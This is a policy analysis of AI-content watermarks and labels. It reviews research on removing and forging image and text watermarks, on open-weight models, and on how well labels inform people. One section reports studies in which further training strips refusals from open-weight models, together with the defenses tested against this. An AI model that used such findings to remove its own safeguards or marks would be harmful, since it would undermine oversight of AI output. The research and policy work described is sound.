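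In 2023, OpenAI withdrew a text detector that did not rely on marks because its accuracy was low, though this is weak evidence about commercial products in 2026. In June 2026, Bontcheva and colleagues judged that forensic detection, which also works without marks, was not yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's requirements. Their code of practice allows companies to offer it in addition to marks and to show the results only to verified experts.

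Gowal and colleagues point out that even a reliable mark-free detector of AI images would typically not identify where an image came from. A newspaper might learn that a picture was synthetic but not which company's system had made it.

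## Do marks survive editing, removal and forgery?

People may damage a mark by accident, such as by cropping a picture or rewriting a paragraph. They may also remove it on purpose, or forge it by putting it on content that shouldn't carry it. Cao and colleagues treat survival and protection against forgery as separate properties, and a watermark can have one without the other.

Forgery may do the most legal damage. A lost mark leaves viewers about where they were before marks existed, but a forged one gives them a reason to disbelieve real evidence. Suppose a bystander films a police officer beating a protester, and someone adds an AI company's mark to the video. The police can cite a detector's result to claim the video is AI-generated, and a newspaper or court may reject it. China's rules are particularly vulnerable to forgery because platforms there must act on metadata that doesn't have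 to be signed. The EU code's signed metadata is much harder to forge, but most watermarks have no comparable protection.

### Ordinary changes to images

Gowal and colleagues tested a version of Google's SynthID, meant for use outside the company, on 10,000 photographs. They altered the pictures in 30 ways that phones and social media apps make easy, including cropping, rotation, compression, filters and added text. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each alteration was random, and 99.72% when it was at the test's maximum. For the best of seven rival watermarks, the figures were 90.6% and 83.4%. Marks were hardest to detect after a combination of alterations, but even at maximum strength the detector found 98.1% of SynthID marks, compared with between 4% and 56% for the rivals.

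Google wrote the list of alterations and designed its watermark to withstand them, so the comparison is probably biased toward SynthID. But the list is reasonable. Gowal and colleagues point out that earlier tests often left out simple changes such as flipping a picture or rotating it slightly.

The information inside a watermark is more fragile than the watermark itself. This version of SynthID carries a 136-bit message. After the harshest combinations of edits, the decoder read about 89% of the bits correctly and got around 14 wrong. A picture could therefore still be identifiable as AI-made after losing the details that California's SB 942 requires in a mark. Companies can add error correction, but this uses some of the 136 bits.

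People increasingly edit pictures by telling an AI system what to change. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) tested eight academic watermarks against five such editors, which swapped objects, replaced backgrounds or changed the style. None of the edits was intended to remove a watermark. Lee and Cho then separately applied each of seven further distortions, including compression and blur, to the edited pictures. They aimed for a false positive rate of 1%. The ranges below cover the five editors, with 500 edited pictures for each.

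| Watermark | Detected after AI editing | Detected after editing and one distortion (average of seven) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR, TAG-WM, T2SMark, Gaussian Shading | 100% | At least 99% |

In a separate test, Lee and Cho edited pictures five times in a row. Detection of the Tree-Ring watermark fell from 98% to 6%, while detection of five of the eight watermarks stayed at 100%. But for most of those five, the detectors' scores had moved closer to the scores of unmarked pictures. A watermark can therefore be close to failing while its detection rate is still 100%, so a regulator would learn more from the scores.

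The results also depend heavily on which alterations the testers choose. PRC did well in Lee and Cho's benchmark, which tested seven distortions. But Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* that a routine edit not among those seven consistently erased the PRC mark and left the picture looking intact.

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) reports detecting 92% of marked images, but those images were unaltered and the false positive rate was allowed to reach 20%. At that rate, about 2,000 of every 10,000 genuine photographs would trigger a false alarm, compared with about ten at the rate Gowal and colleagues used. The 92% therefore can't be compared directly with the 90.6% detection rate of SynthID's best rival.

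There is little evidence from pictures in circulation. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) checked 400 images from X for OpenAI's SynthID marks. It found marks that had survived posting on 36 of the AI-generated images, and none on images that weren't AI-generated. Most of the AI-generated images had no mark, apparently because OpenAI was still introducing the watermark. The lack of false positives is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of nearly 1%.

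### Edited and paraphrased text

Text watermarks are much easier to damage. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, calculate the effect of replacing tokens at random. In SynthID-Text, each token's score also depends on the four tokens before it, so one replacement can spoil five scores. If an editor replaces 10% of the tokens, about 59% of the scores (0.9⁵) survive.

The detector can't tell which scores survived, so it has to average them all, including the spoiled ones. The signal shrinks to 59% of its original strength while the chance fluctuations stay the same. Because certainty grows only with the square root of a text's length, the detector needs a longer text to be equally sure:

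length needed = original length / (1 − δ)¹⁰

Here δ is the share of tokens replaced. At 10%, the text must be 2.9 times as long, and at 20%, more than nine times as long. A company that counted only the surviving scores and ignored the noise from the replaced tokens would overestimate how much editing its watermark can survive. For a text of 4,000 tokens in Delbianco and colleagues' simulation, it would promise that the watermark survives 36% replacement when the true limit is 20%.

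With 10% of the tokens replaced and false positives held to about 1%, the simulated detector confirmed the mark in 24% of marked texts at 200 tokens and 90% at 3,200. The simulated watermark was simpler than SynthID-Text, so these figures don't predict how well detection would work for Gemini. But they suggest that light editing will often make the mark impossible to confirm in texts just over the EU code's 200-token limit.

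Tests of real watermarks also show that editing weakens detection. Detection of OpenAI's text watermark drops from about 80% to 17% after a quarter of the words change, according to Rijo's article. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that a single paraphrase by ChatGPT reduced detection to below 30% for every watermark tested. It also cites a very small trial in which paraphrasing defeated SynthID-Text in four cases out of five.

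Translation into another language and back, which the EU code also lists, can do even more damage. If it changed half the tokens at random, only 3% of the scores would survive. Real translations and paraphrases tend to leave some phrases intact, so the loss may be smaller.

Editing also makes a negative result less reliable. Delbianco and colleagues used unedited text to set a detector's threshold so that it would miss 10% of marked texts. When they replaced 15% of the tokens, the detector wrongly reported no support for a watermark in at least 80% of marked texts, and in some conditions nearly all of them. They recommend calibrating detectors on edited text and adding a third answer, "inconclusive." In their simulation, the detector then returned "inconclusive" for most of the marked texts it had missed because of editing.

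### Deliberate removal

Deliberate attacks threaten watermarks more than accidental edits do, because an attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. In a public contest held with the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the winning team reported removing 95.7% of image watermarks with negligible loss of quality.

Newer watermarks are harder to remove, at least by known methods. *SERUM* (2026) presents an image watermark and tests it against removal attacks, mostly on 10,000 images, at a false positive rate of 1%. The detector still found more than 99% of the marks after four of the attacks, and about 90% after two more aggressive ones. After the most destructive attack it found 58%, far more than for any competing watermark. The watermark's developers ran these tests themselves, using existing attacks. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a survey, describes an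 audit of watermarks for one family of image generators. The audit found that a single marked picture could be enough for someone to remove or imitate the mark without the secret key.

Gowal and colleagues describe training a watermark against worst-case attacks as largely unsolved. With SynthID, they aim only to make removal too expensive to carry out at scale for people without access to the software's inner workings. Their published detection rates cover only ordinary alterations. They also note that a company can update its detector at any time but can't change the marks on pictures already in circulation. A weakness discovered in 2028 may therefore affect every picture marked since 2026.

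### Is an unremovable watermark possible?

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove that no watermark can resist removal if three assumptions hold. The attacker must be able to judge whether an altered output is as good as the original, and must be able to make small changes that preserve quality often enough. A long series of these changes must also be able to reach the whole range of good outputs in a reasonable time. An attacker with modest computing power can then almost always obtain an unmarked output at least as good as the marked one, without knowing the key or even which watermark the company uses.

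The proof relies on the false positive rate. A detector that rarely flags unmarked content can recognize only a small share of all the good answers to a request, so an answer drawn from the whole range will probably be unmarked. A student who wants to hide the use of AI can submit any essay that would get the same grade, not just a disguised copy of the marked one. Zhang and colleagues also removed several text and image watermarks in practice, with only minor loss of quality.

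The assumptions about judging quality and reaching the whole range are open to dispute. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both on text. The best automated judge of quality was only about 77% accurate, and errors add up over hundreds of changes. After those changes, language models could still match every altered text to its original, so the process had not come close to covering the whole range. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, or about 10% when human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse.

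This weakens the practical threat more than it weakens the theorem. A text can lose its watermark long before it loses all resemblance to the original, and a quarter of these texts did. The reviewers were ten volunteers, and the language models date from early 2025 or before. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better judges of quality could make the attacks viable, and models have improved a great deal since. Zhang and colleagues predicted that more capable models would help attackers more than defenders.

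Francati and colleagues prove a different limit, which doesn't depend on judging quality, for watermarks that hide a coded string of bits. If someone changes half the bits at random, the string becomes indistinguishable from random bits, which are also what a detector extracts from unmarked content. No detector can recognize the damaged mark without also flagging unmarked content. The limit can't be tightened, because codes can be designed to survive changes to just under half the bits. The routine edit that erased PRC changed about half the bits in its string.

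These results rule out a law that demands an unremovable mark, but Article 50 of the AI Act has a feasibility clause and doesn't demand one. Zhang and colleagues still think weaker watermarks are worth having, because they make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient and help developers keep AI-generated text out of training data. Photoshop's banknote check is useful for a similar reason, since it mainly deters casual copying. The argument is strongest for images, where removing a mark takes some skill, and weaker for text, because anyone can ask a chatbot to paraphrase it.

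### Forged marks

A highly durable watermark may also be easier to forge. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) found that the Gaussian Shading watermark resisted removal but failed against forgery, while Stable Signature did the reverse. The paper's own design did well against both, with 99% accuracy under removal and 96.3% under forgery. Gaussian Shading was among the four most durable watermarks in Lee and Cho's benchmark, so a law that rewarded durability alone would have favored a watermark that people could forge onto genuine photographs.

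Another approach is to make forgery detectable. *Reject and Report* (2026) describes a watermark whose detector can accept a mark, reject it, or warn that it has been forged. Compressing or blurring a properly marked picture must not trigger the warning. In tests with several such distortions, the detector gave false warnings for at most 1% of marked images and accepted at least 85.5%. Some separate forgery detectors did much worse, and one gave false warnings for more than 95% of blurred pictures.

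Gowal and colleagues suggest that a company accept a mark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint of something its system generated. A forged mark on a bystander's video would fail this check. But the company would have to keep fingerprints of everything its users make, and false matches would become more common as the collection grew.

Text watermarks can also be forged. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* cites attacks that removed and forged three of them, including SynthID-Text. It argues that a court may misinterpret even a correctly detected watermark.

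### What could a legal threshold say?

A robustness rule needs a list of alterations, a limit on how much they may spoil the content, a maximum false positive rate and a minimum detection rate. Bontcheva and colleagues supplied the list in the EU code but left out the rates. A clause for images that included all four might read:

> The regulator shall remove the metadata from a sample of the provider's marked images and apply each alteration in the annex, and any two in combination. The alterations must be mild enough that a panel of viewers judges the images still fit for their original use. The provider's detector must find the mark in at least 95% of the altered images. At the same threshold, it may report a mark in no more than 0.1% of unmarked images altered in the same ways.

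Removing the metadata matters because the EU code judges a company's marks together, so a picture that kept its metadata could pass even if it had lost its watermark. The viewers prevent disputes about whether the regulator has cropped a picture beyond recognition. The single threshold stops a company from using a lenient threshold to find its marks and a strict one to avoid false positives.

Google's version of SynthID would probably pass. Its worst published figure is 98.1%, but that averages several combinations, and the clause would apply to each separately. The rivals in Google's test would fail, since the best of them averaged about 81% after color changes and 84% after changes such as cropping and rotation. The clause could therefore leave every image generator in Europe dependent on a single supplier. A lower minimum for the first few years would give competitors time to catch up,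 and independent testing might show that some are already better than Google's figures suggest.

Few academic tests are large enough to show compliance. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs to check about 3,000 unmarked images for each alteration and get no false alarms. Lee and Cho checked their thresholds with 600 images, which is enough for a rate of 1%.

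The annex would need regular additions. The EU code's examples of ordinary processing don't include editing by AI, although its examples of malicious behavior include "regeneration". The annex would also have to list the routine edit that defeated PRC. Otherwise, a watermark that anyone could erase by accident would satisfy the clause.

No current text watermark is likely to meet the same standard. OpenAI's would detect fewer than 95% of unedited 200-token passages, even at ten times the permitted false positive rate. A law could instead require companies to publish detection rates for different text lengths, languages and amounts of editing, as Delbianco and colleagues propose. Regulators could later set a minimum rate for the lengths at which several companies had shown they could meet it.

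A fixed minimum would also work badly for deliberate removal, because one newly discovered attack could put a compliant company in breach overnight, and the company couldn't repair the marks it had already issued. A more sensible rule would require independent experts to attack each watermark every year and report how often they succeeded, what the attacks cost and how much they degraded the pictures. The experts should also try to forge marks. A company whose detector accepts forgeries should have to fix or withdraw the detector quickly, since each false result could discredit a real photograph.

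## Can the rules reach models that anyone can download?

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. When people use ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers generate the output, add the watermark and sign the metadata. With an open-weight model, the user's computer generates the output, and any watermarking or signing happens there too. Someone who wants unmarked pictures can therefore run a model that never adds a watermark instead of trying to remove one.

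Large companies watermark text with software that is separate from the model and adjusts the choice of each word. Whoever runs the model decides whether to use that software. Signing metadata requires a private key, and a company that included its key in the download would let anyone sign anything with it. Developers train refusals into the model's weights, but further training can weaken the refusals.

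Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 image generators before marking became compulsory in the EU. Eight of the ten services whose companies had trained their own models marked their images. Only 11 of the other 40 did, and some of those marked only part of their output. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which develop popular open-weight image models, supplied a watermark with some of their models. The researchers found it in a few apps, but not in many others that used the two companies' models.

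### Watermarks built into the weights

Researchers have tried to solve this by changing the model's weights so that it produces marked text whatever software runs it. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the last layer of a language model, which gives each possible next token its score. The change raises the scores of certain tokens, depending on the meaning of the preceding text. The detector compares how likely a passage is under the marked model and under the original, which the developer keeps private. The method therefore can't protect models whose original weights are already public.

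In tests on two models with 7 billion parameters, the detector found the mark in nearly every 200-token news passage at a false positive rate of 1%. The marked models did about as well as the originals on three standard tests of ability. After another model paraphrased the passages, the detector found the mark in 91% of those from one marked model and 79% of those from the other, at the same false positive rate.

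But people often change a model after downloading it. They compress it to run on a cheaper computer, or fine-tune it (train it further for a particular use). Bakshi and colleagues compared four watermarks on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, after compressing it and after training it to follow instructions. The table shows the share of watermarked texts detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

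| Watermark | Original marked model | After compression | News text after instruction training | Answers after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Unremovable | 99% | 99% | 97% | 71% |
| KGW Distilled | 99% | 98% | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 85% | 85% | 78% | 30% |

Compression did almost no damage to the watermarks, as *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) had also found. Instruction training did much more damage, and it did so in the answers, which are what most people want from a chatbot. Unremovable matched OpenStamp in the answers, but it favors the same tokens in every context, which makes the pattern easier for an attacker to work out. All four marks faded when the researchers tried to erase them with up to 60 million tokens of further training, though OpenStamp lasted longest.

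Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) got worse results from ordinary fine-tuning in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. They trained a newer Llama model to imitate a watermarked version of itself, the same approach as KGW Distilled. The detection rate was about 98% at first. After fine-tuning on subjects such as mathematics or German, it fell to 15–25% in that subject and 28–40% in others. In the other study, the rate for KGW Distilled was still 95% on news text. The two studies used different models and training data, so a law that required a mark to "survive fine-tuning" would have to specify how much fine-tuning and on what data.

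Users also merge models, combining the weights of two or more into one. More than 40,000 merged models are available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and merging tends to remove watermarks even when nobody intends it to. To prepare their model for this, Scharff and colleagues blended it with its unmarked original at each step of training and adjusted it so that the blend would still be marked. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. Quality fell no more than with the ordinary version of the watermark. The training took about 48 GPU-hours instead of 16, which is a trivial amount of computing for a company that develops models.

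Image models can carry built-in marks too, with a modest loss of quality. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes training a watermark into the decoder, the component that produces the final pixels. The marked pictures typically differed from the originals by about 3% of the brightness range (a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels), which is very hard to notice without the original for comparison. *MOLM* (2025) puts the mark in a small set of extra weights and reports pictures that look the same as unmarked ones. Either mark lasts only as long as the user leaves that part of the model unchanged.

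### Refusals and further training

Built-in refusals have proved even less durable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1, and considered only modified models that kept at least 90% of their score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one modification raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Preliminary tests on two much larger models gave similar results.

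Five of the 21 models had defenses against tampering. The most effective defense lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but even before any tampering, the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the ability test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A developer who used this defense would give up much of the model's usefulness for a small gain in safety.

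Hossain and colleagues also found that training on harmless material weakened refusals. A company that adapted a downloaded model for customer service could therefore breach a refusal rule by accident. Some defenses did better in a milder test where only 2% of the training data was harmful. In the best case, harmfulness after training fell from 0.56 to 0.07, so these defenses may be more useful against carelessness than against a determined attacker.

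A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, and filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The models resisted 300 million tokens of further training on biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

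Those 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model, so a well-funded group could train on many more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering suits specialized knowledge better than most other risks, because a developer can remove papers on virology, but a model needs only ordinary English to write a scam email.

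A refusal rate is also a poor measure of filtering. A filtered model might respond to a question about making a pathogen more infectious with a wrong answer, which a simple test would count as a failure to refuse. A model that could answer correctly but refused would pass, even if a little training would remove the refusals. It makes more sense to test what open-weight models can do after modification.

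### What the laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems, such as apps and websites, not to the models inside them. Under Article 50, a developer that only publishes weights doesn't have to mark outputs, but a company that builds an app on those weights does. A political consultant who makes a deepfake with a downloaded model must still label it, because the deployer's duty to label deepfakes applies whatever tool was used.

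The EU code (Bontcheva and colleagues) also lets signatories who publish open-source systems or models replace the usual ban on removing metadata with a note in the documentation that keeping the marks is good practice. Signatories don't have to keep signing keys secure where that is impossible, such as when the software runs on a user's own computer. The code encourages model developers to build in watermarks but doesn't require it.

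The allowance for open-source licenses is sensible, since a developer can't police thousands of anonymous users. The lack of a duty on model developers is harder to defend. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that nearly all the apps that disclosed whose model they used had one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Those two developers could have given most of these apps a watermark by default, but the Act instead relies on every app builder to add or preserve one.

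California tries to reach modified models through licenses. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, a provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company by contract to preserve the system's ability to add hidden marks. If the provider learns that the company has disabled the marks, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the company must stop using the system. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes these terms as they stood when the law took effect in August 2026.

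This could work for a business customer with a negotiated contract. It makes little sense for weights published under the common MIT or Apache licenses, which are irrevocable. The developer also usually doesn't know who has downloaded the weights.

From January 1, 2027, California AB 853 also prohibits websites that host models from knowingly offering systems that don't add the required marks. The penalty for a site that does is unclear. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a commentary from August 2026, assumes that hosting sites face the law's $5,000 penalties, but Morgan Lewis lists only AI providers, large platforms and makers of recording devices as liable for them.

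SB 1000 would have gone much further. The version before the California Assembly in August 2026 removed the threshold of a million monthly users, so a hobbyist who published a modified image model would have had the same basic duties as Google. It shortened the deadline for revoking a license to 72 hours, but only for licensees the provider could identify, and it did not require providers to monitor them. The bill also required marks that are extraordinarily difficult to remove, where technically feasible. The deeper problem, according to the commentary, is that nobody can yet make such a mark for a model that users control, so either the feasibility clause would excuse open-weight models altogether or publishing them would be illegal.

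China puts more of the burden on distributors. Its labeling checks by app stores cover apps built on open-weight models, and its duties on platforms can extend to an unmarked picture that someone made at home. But the platform then has to detect that the picture is AI-generated without the help of a mark.

### Which tools do people use to cause harm?

Reliable figures on this are scarce, partly because unmarked content is hard to trace, but there are well-known cases involving both online services and downloaded models. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualized images of real women and children on a large scale. Anyone with an account could do this, and a rule for large services would have covered it. But the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery, reported in 2023 that offenders were downloading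 image models and running them offline, where no company could see what they made.

AI companies publish reports about propagandists and scammers who use their services. These reports show that plenty of people do harm with mainstream tools, but they can't show what share of all AI misuse those tools account for. OpenAI can examine the accounts of people who misuse ChatGPT, but a developer has no record of how people use a model on their own laptops.

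The share probably varies a lot by type of harm. Someone writing a scam email can use almost any chatbot, because the request looks much like ordinary business writing. People making sexual images of children have far more reason to run a model privately, since the large services try to block such requests and report them to the authorities.

### Is partial coverage worth having?

The case for regulating only large services is that most people use whatever tool is convenient. Google's watermark alone is in billions of images and video frames. The SB 1000 commentary estimates that California's threshold of a million users limits the law to perhaps a dozen companies, all with lawyers and experience marking content. A state can supervise that many companies. Extending the same duties to every hobbyist would cost a great deal, and its main effect might be that hosting sites block Californians.

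The case against the rules is that the people who worry lawmakers most can switch to tools that don't mark their output. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) names nonconsensual pornography, scams and targeted political disinformation as the harms at issue. The people who cause these harms have good reasons to avoid marks, and as with copy bits, they need only one kind of device or program that ignores the rule.

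Partial marking could also make forgeries more convincing. Suppose an editor receives 1,000 realistic pictures, half of them AI-generated, and 80% of the AI pictures carry a mark that a detector always finds. The detector flags 400, and 100 of the remaining 600 (17%) are fake. Now suppose the pictures concern an election and most forgers have chosen tools that don't add marks, so only 20% of the fakes are marked. The detector flags 100, and 400 of the remaining 900 (44%) are fake. An editor who had learned from everyday pictures to trust unmarked ones would be misled much more often. Visible labels may similarly make people more likely to trust unlabeled content, an effect researchers have tested in experiments.

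This is a good reason not to treat an unmarked picture as genuine, but it is a weak argument against marking. In the election example, the detector still correctly identified 100 fakes, and the editor was better off than with no marks at all, provided they didn't read too much into a negative result. Detection tools and platforms should therefore display a plain warning that a missing mark doesn't prove a picture is genuine.

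Partial coverage is a more serious problem for refusal rules than for marking rules. Each additional service that marks its pictures makes more AI content identifiable, but someone seeking help with a weapon needs only one capable model that will answer. Refusals at the large services still matter when their models are more capable than anything people can download. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that downloadable models usually lag by six to twelve months. A refusal rule that covered only the large services might delay access to a dangerous ability by about that long, which would give governments and companies some time to prepare defenses.

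## Do prescribed visible labels inform people?

People don't need a detector to read a visible label, and a campaign that makes a video with a downloaded model can add a label as easily as a campaign that uses ChatGPT. But the label only works if people notice it and understand what it means. A law can specify the label's size and duration, or it can require only that people be able to see it.

### Fixed sizes and flexible ones

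American television had rules on label size long before AI. In a political advertisement about a candidate, the sponsor's name must appear for at least four seconds in letters at least 4% of the screen's height, according to the FCC's *Sections 73.1212, 76.1615 and 76.1715, Sponsorship Identification* (2025). The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) sets the same minimums for cable. China's figures for AI labels are 5% of the picture's shortest side and two seconds.

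On a television picture 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, the American rule requires letters 43 pixels high and the Chinese rule 54. If the same picture is upright, as on a phone, the American figure rises to 77 because the height is now the longer side, while the Chinese figure stays at 54. The American rule was designed for television sets, whose screens are wider than they are high.

Neither percentage guarantees that people can read the label. On a phone screen 7 centimeters wide, China's 5% rule produces letters 3.5 millimeters high. If an app shows the video in a three-column grid, the letters shrink to about 1.2 millimeters, smaller than newspaper print. Someone who sees only a clip from the middle of the video would also miss a two-second label.

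India's draft rules would have required a label covering 10% of an image. On a square picture 1,000 pixels wide, that would be a band 100 pixels high across the full width, whereas the words "AI-generated" at China's minimum size would cover roughly 2%. India's final rules dropped the 10% figure, according to the law firm Freshfields. In April 2026 the government proposed a more specific rule on duration, which ThePrint reports would keep the label on screen throughout.

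The EU code lets deployers choose the size as long as the label is "clear and distinguishable." Bontcheva and colleagues add that it should be recognizable without sustained attention and visible against any background. Pale letters over a bright sky would therefore fail in Europe, although they could pass China's 5% test. But a European advertiser can't confirm that a small grey icon complies by measuring it. According to the National Law Review, "clear and distinguishable" is basically the only guidance on size, and no case law exists yet.

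The EU's free icons reduce this uncertainty, though using one doesn't prove compliance. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) reports that the European Commission tested the icons on users, and that the basic icon did better on every measure when it came with a text label such as "modified". The code requires only the letters "AI" and encourages the extra word, so a deployer can comply by using the version that did worse. There may be a legal reason for this. PPC Land cites the law firm Bird & Bird's point that calling a work "generated" could suggest it has no human author, which might deprive it of copyright protection.

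### Do people believe labeled content less?

Three recent experiments tested labels on different kinds of content. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts in April 2025, six of them with AI images, and asked whether the events in them had happened. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw "AI-generated" or "Misleading" on three of the AI images.

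Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 posts. The posts combined true and false claims with photographs and AI images, so the researchers could separate the effect of a label from the effect of the claim's truth.

The third experiment used text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

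| Experiment | What participants judged | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Whether the event in an AI image took place, from 0 to 1 | 0.09 lower (0.27 standard deviations) |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Whether a false claim with an AI image was true | 84.9% correct with labels, 82.1% without |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Support for the policy, from 0 to 100 | 0.1 points, not statistically significant |

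Labels on images have a real but small effect. In the second experiment, they corrected about three judgments in every hundred. In the first, "Misleading" worked no better than "AI-generated", though it sounds like a stronger warning.

The argument raised support for the policy by almost 10 points on average, and it was about as persuasive with an AI label as without one. Of the people told that an AI wrote it, 95% believed the label. The study could have missed a difference of up to about 2 points, but a large effect is unlikely.

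These results are compatible. A picture of an event is evidence only if a camera recorded it, so learning that AI made the picture removes the reason to believe it. But an argument for paying athletes can be equally good whoever wrote it. Labels should therefore be most useful on realistic images and recordings, and much less useful against AI-written propaganda. The words "expert AI model" may also have made the argument seem more authoritative than a plain label would have.

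Other studies have found that text labels have some effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested them on a representative sample of British adults. People judged labeled text less accurate, but the broader effects were limited.

The evidence on sharing is mixed. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research in which labels about AI origin reduced belief in misleading posts but hardly changed whether people intended to engage with them. Labels that warned of possible deception were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites other studies in which engagement with AI-labeled content fell, which would give creators a reason not to disclose AI use.

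Creators who disclose their use of AI may also lose trust. *Unspectacular Feed* summarizes 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. An advertiser who follows the rules could therefore be trusted less than a competitor who ignores them.

Most of these experiments probably overstate how much attention labels get. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants to look for false claims and showed each post beside a question about it, whereas people scrolling through a feed spend only a few seconds on a post. The researchers also held focus groups with 18 social media users, many of whom hadn't noticed AI labels on platforms that already had them.

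### True claims and unlabeled pictures

An AI label describes how a picture was made, but many people treat it as a judgment of whether the post is true. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs, which had no label. Real photographs with false captions are an old and common kind of misinformation, and AI labeling rules don't cover them.

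Across all the posts, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their average score on a standard measure of this ability, where zero means guessing, was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without. The difference was barely statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence of harm, but it also gives little support to the idea that labels make people think more critically.

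In a smaller experiment with 433 participants, labels lowered trust in true posts about science and raised it in false ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. Labels reduced belief in false claims in the larger experiment, so their effect may depend on the subject or on whether the post relies on a picture.

Pawelczyk and colleagues measured how labeling some images affected trust in the unlabeled ones. Trust in unlabeled images rose by 0.019 on their scale, about a fifth as much as it fell for labeled images. Part of this rise is a benefit, because it was clearest for genuine photographs, at 0.024. For unlabeled AI images it was 0.011, too small to distinguish from zero.

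These figures suggest how many AI images need labels for the policy to help. If a label lowers trust in an AI image by 0.091, and trust in each unlabeled AI image rises by 0.019, average trust in AI images falls when more than about one in six is labeled. This threshold is only a guide, because trust in unlabeled AI images may rise more when labels are more common. It also treats all images as equally important, although one unlabeled fake of a candidate could do more damage than labels on many cartoons prevent.

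Explaining the labels better may not solve this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research on warning labels in which unlabeled items gained credibility even after participants read an explanation of the labeling policy. It also describes a study by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people identical Airbnb profiles and said that either a person or an AI had written them. People trusted the supposedly AI-written profiles less only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. Labels may therefore lose some of their effect as AI content becomes ordinary.

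### China's survey

China has had compulsory labels for longer than the EU and has published some figures on how people responded. One month after the rules took effect, the secretariat of the country's cybersecurity standards committee surveyed internet users. Of those surveyed, 76.4% said they had clearly noticed more labels on social media, news sites and video platforms, and 60% said the labels helped them identify AI content. Yu Yonghe, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, reported the results in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*.

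The first figure is plausible, since platforms had just started adding labels in large numbers. But Yu doesn't give the sample size, the questions or how the committee chose respondents, and the committee had written guidance for the labeling system. The survey also collected opinions, and a person who finds a label helpful may still take it to mean that the post is false.

The experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues shows that such answers can be unreliable. Three-quarters of the participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms, although the labels had made participants slightly worse at the task. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67% reported noticing AI images without a label, although there were none. The question may have prompted that answer. A more useful survey would show people a set of posts and count how many they identify correctly.

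### Chatbots that must say they are AI

The EU requires companies to tell people when they are communicating with a chatbot or virtual assistant, as the German law firm Heuking (2026) explains. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers must say so when a customer clearly asks.

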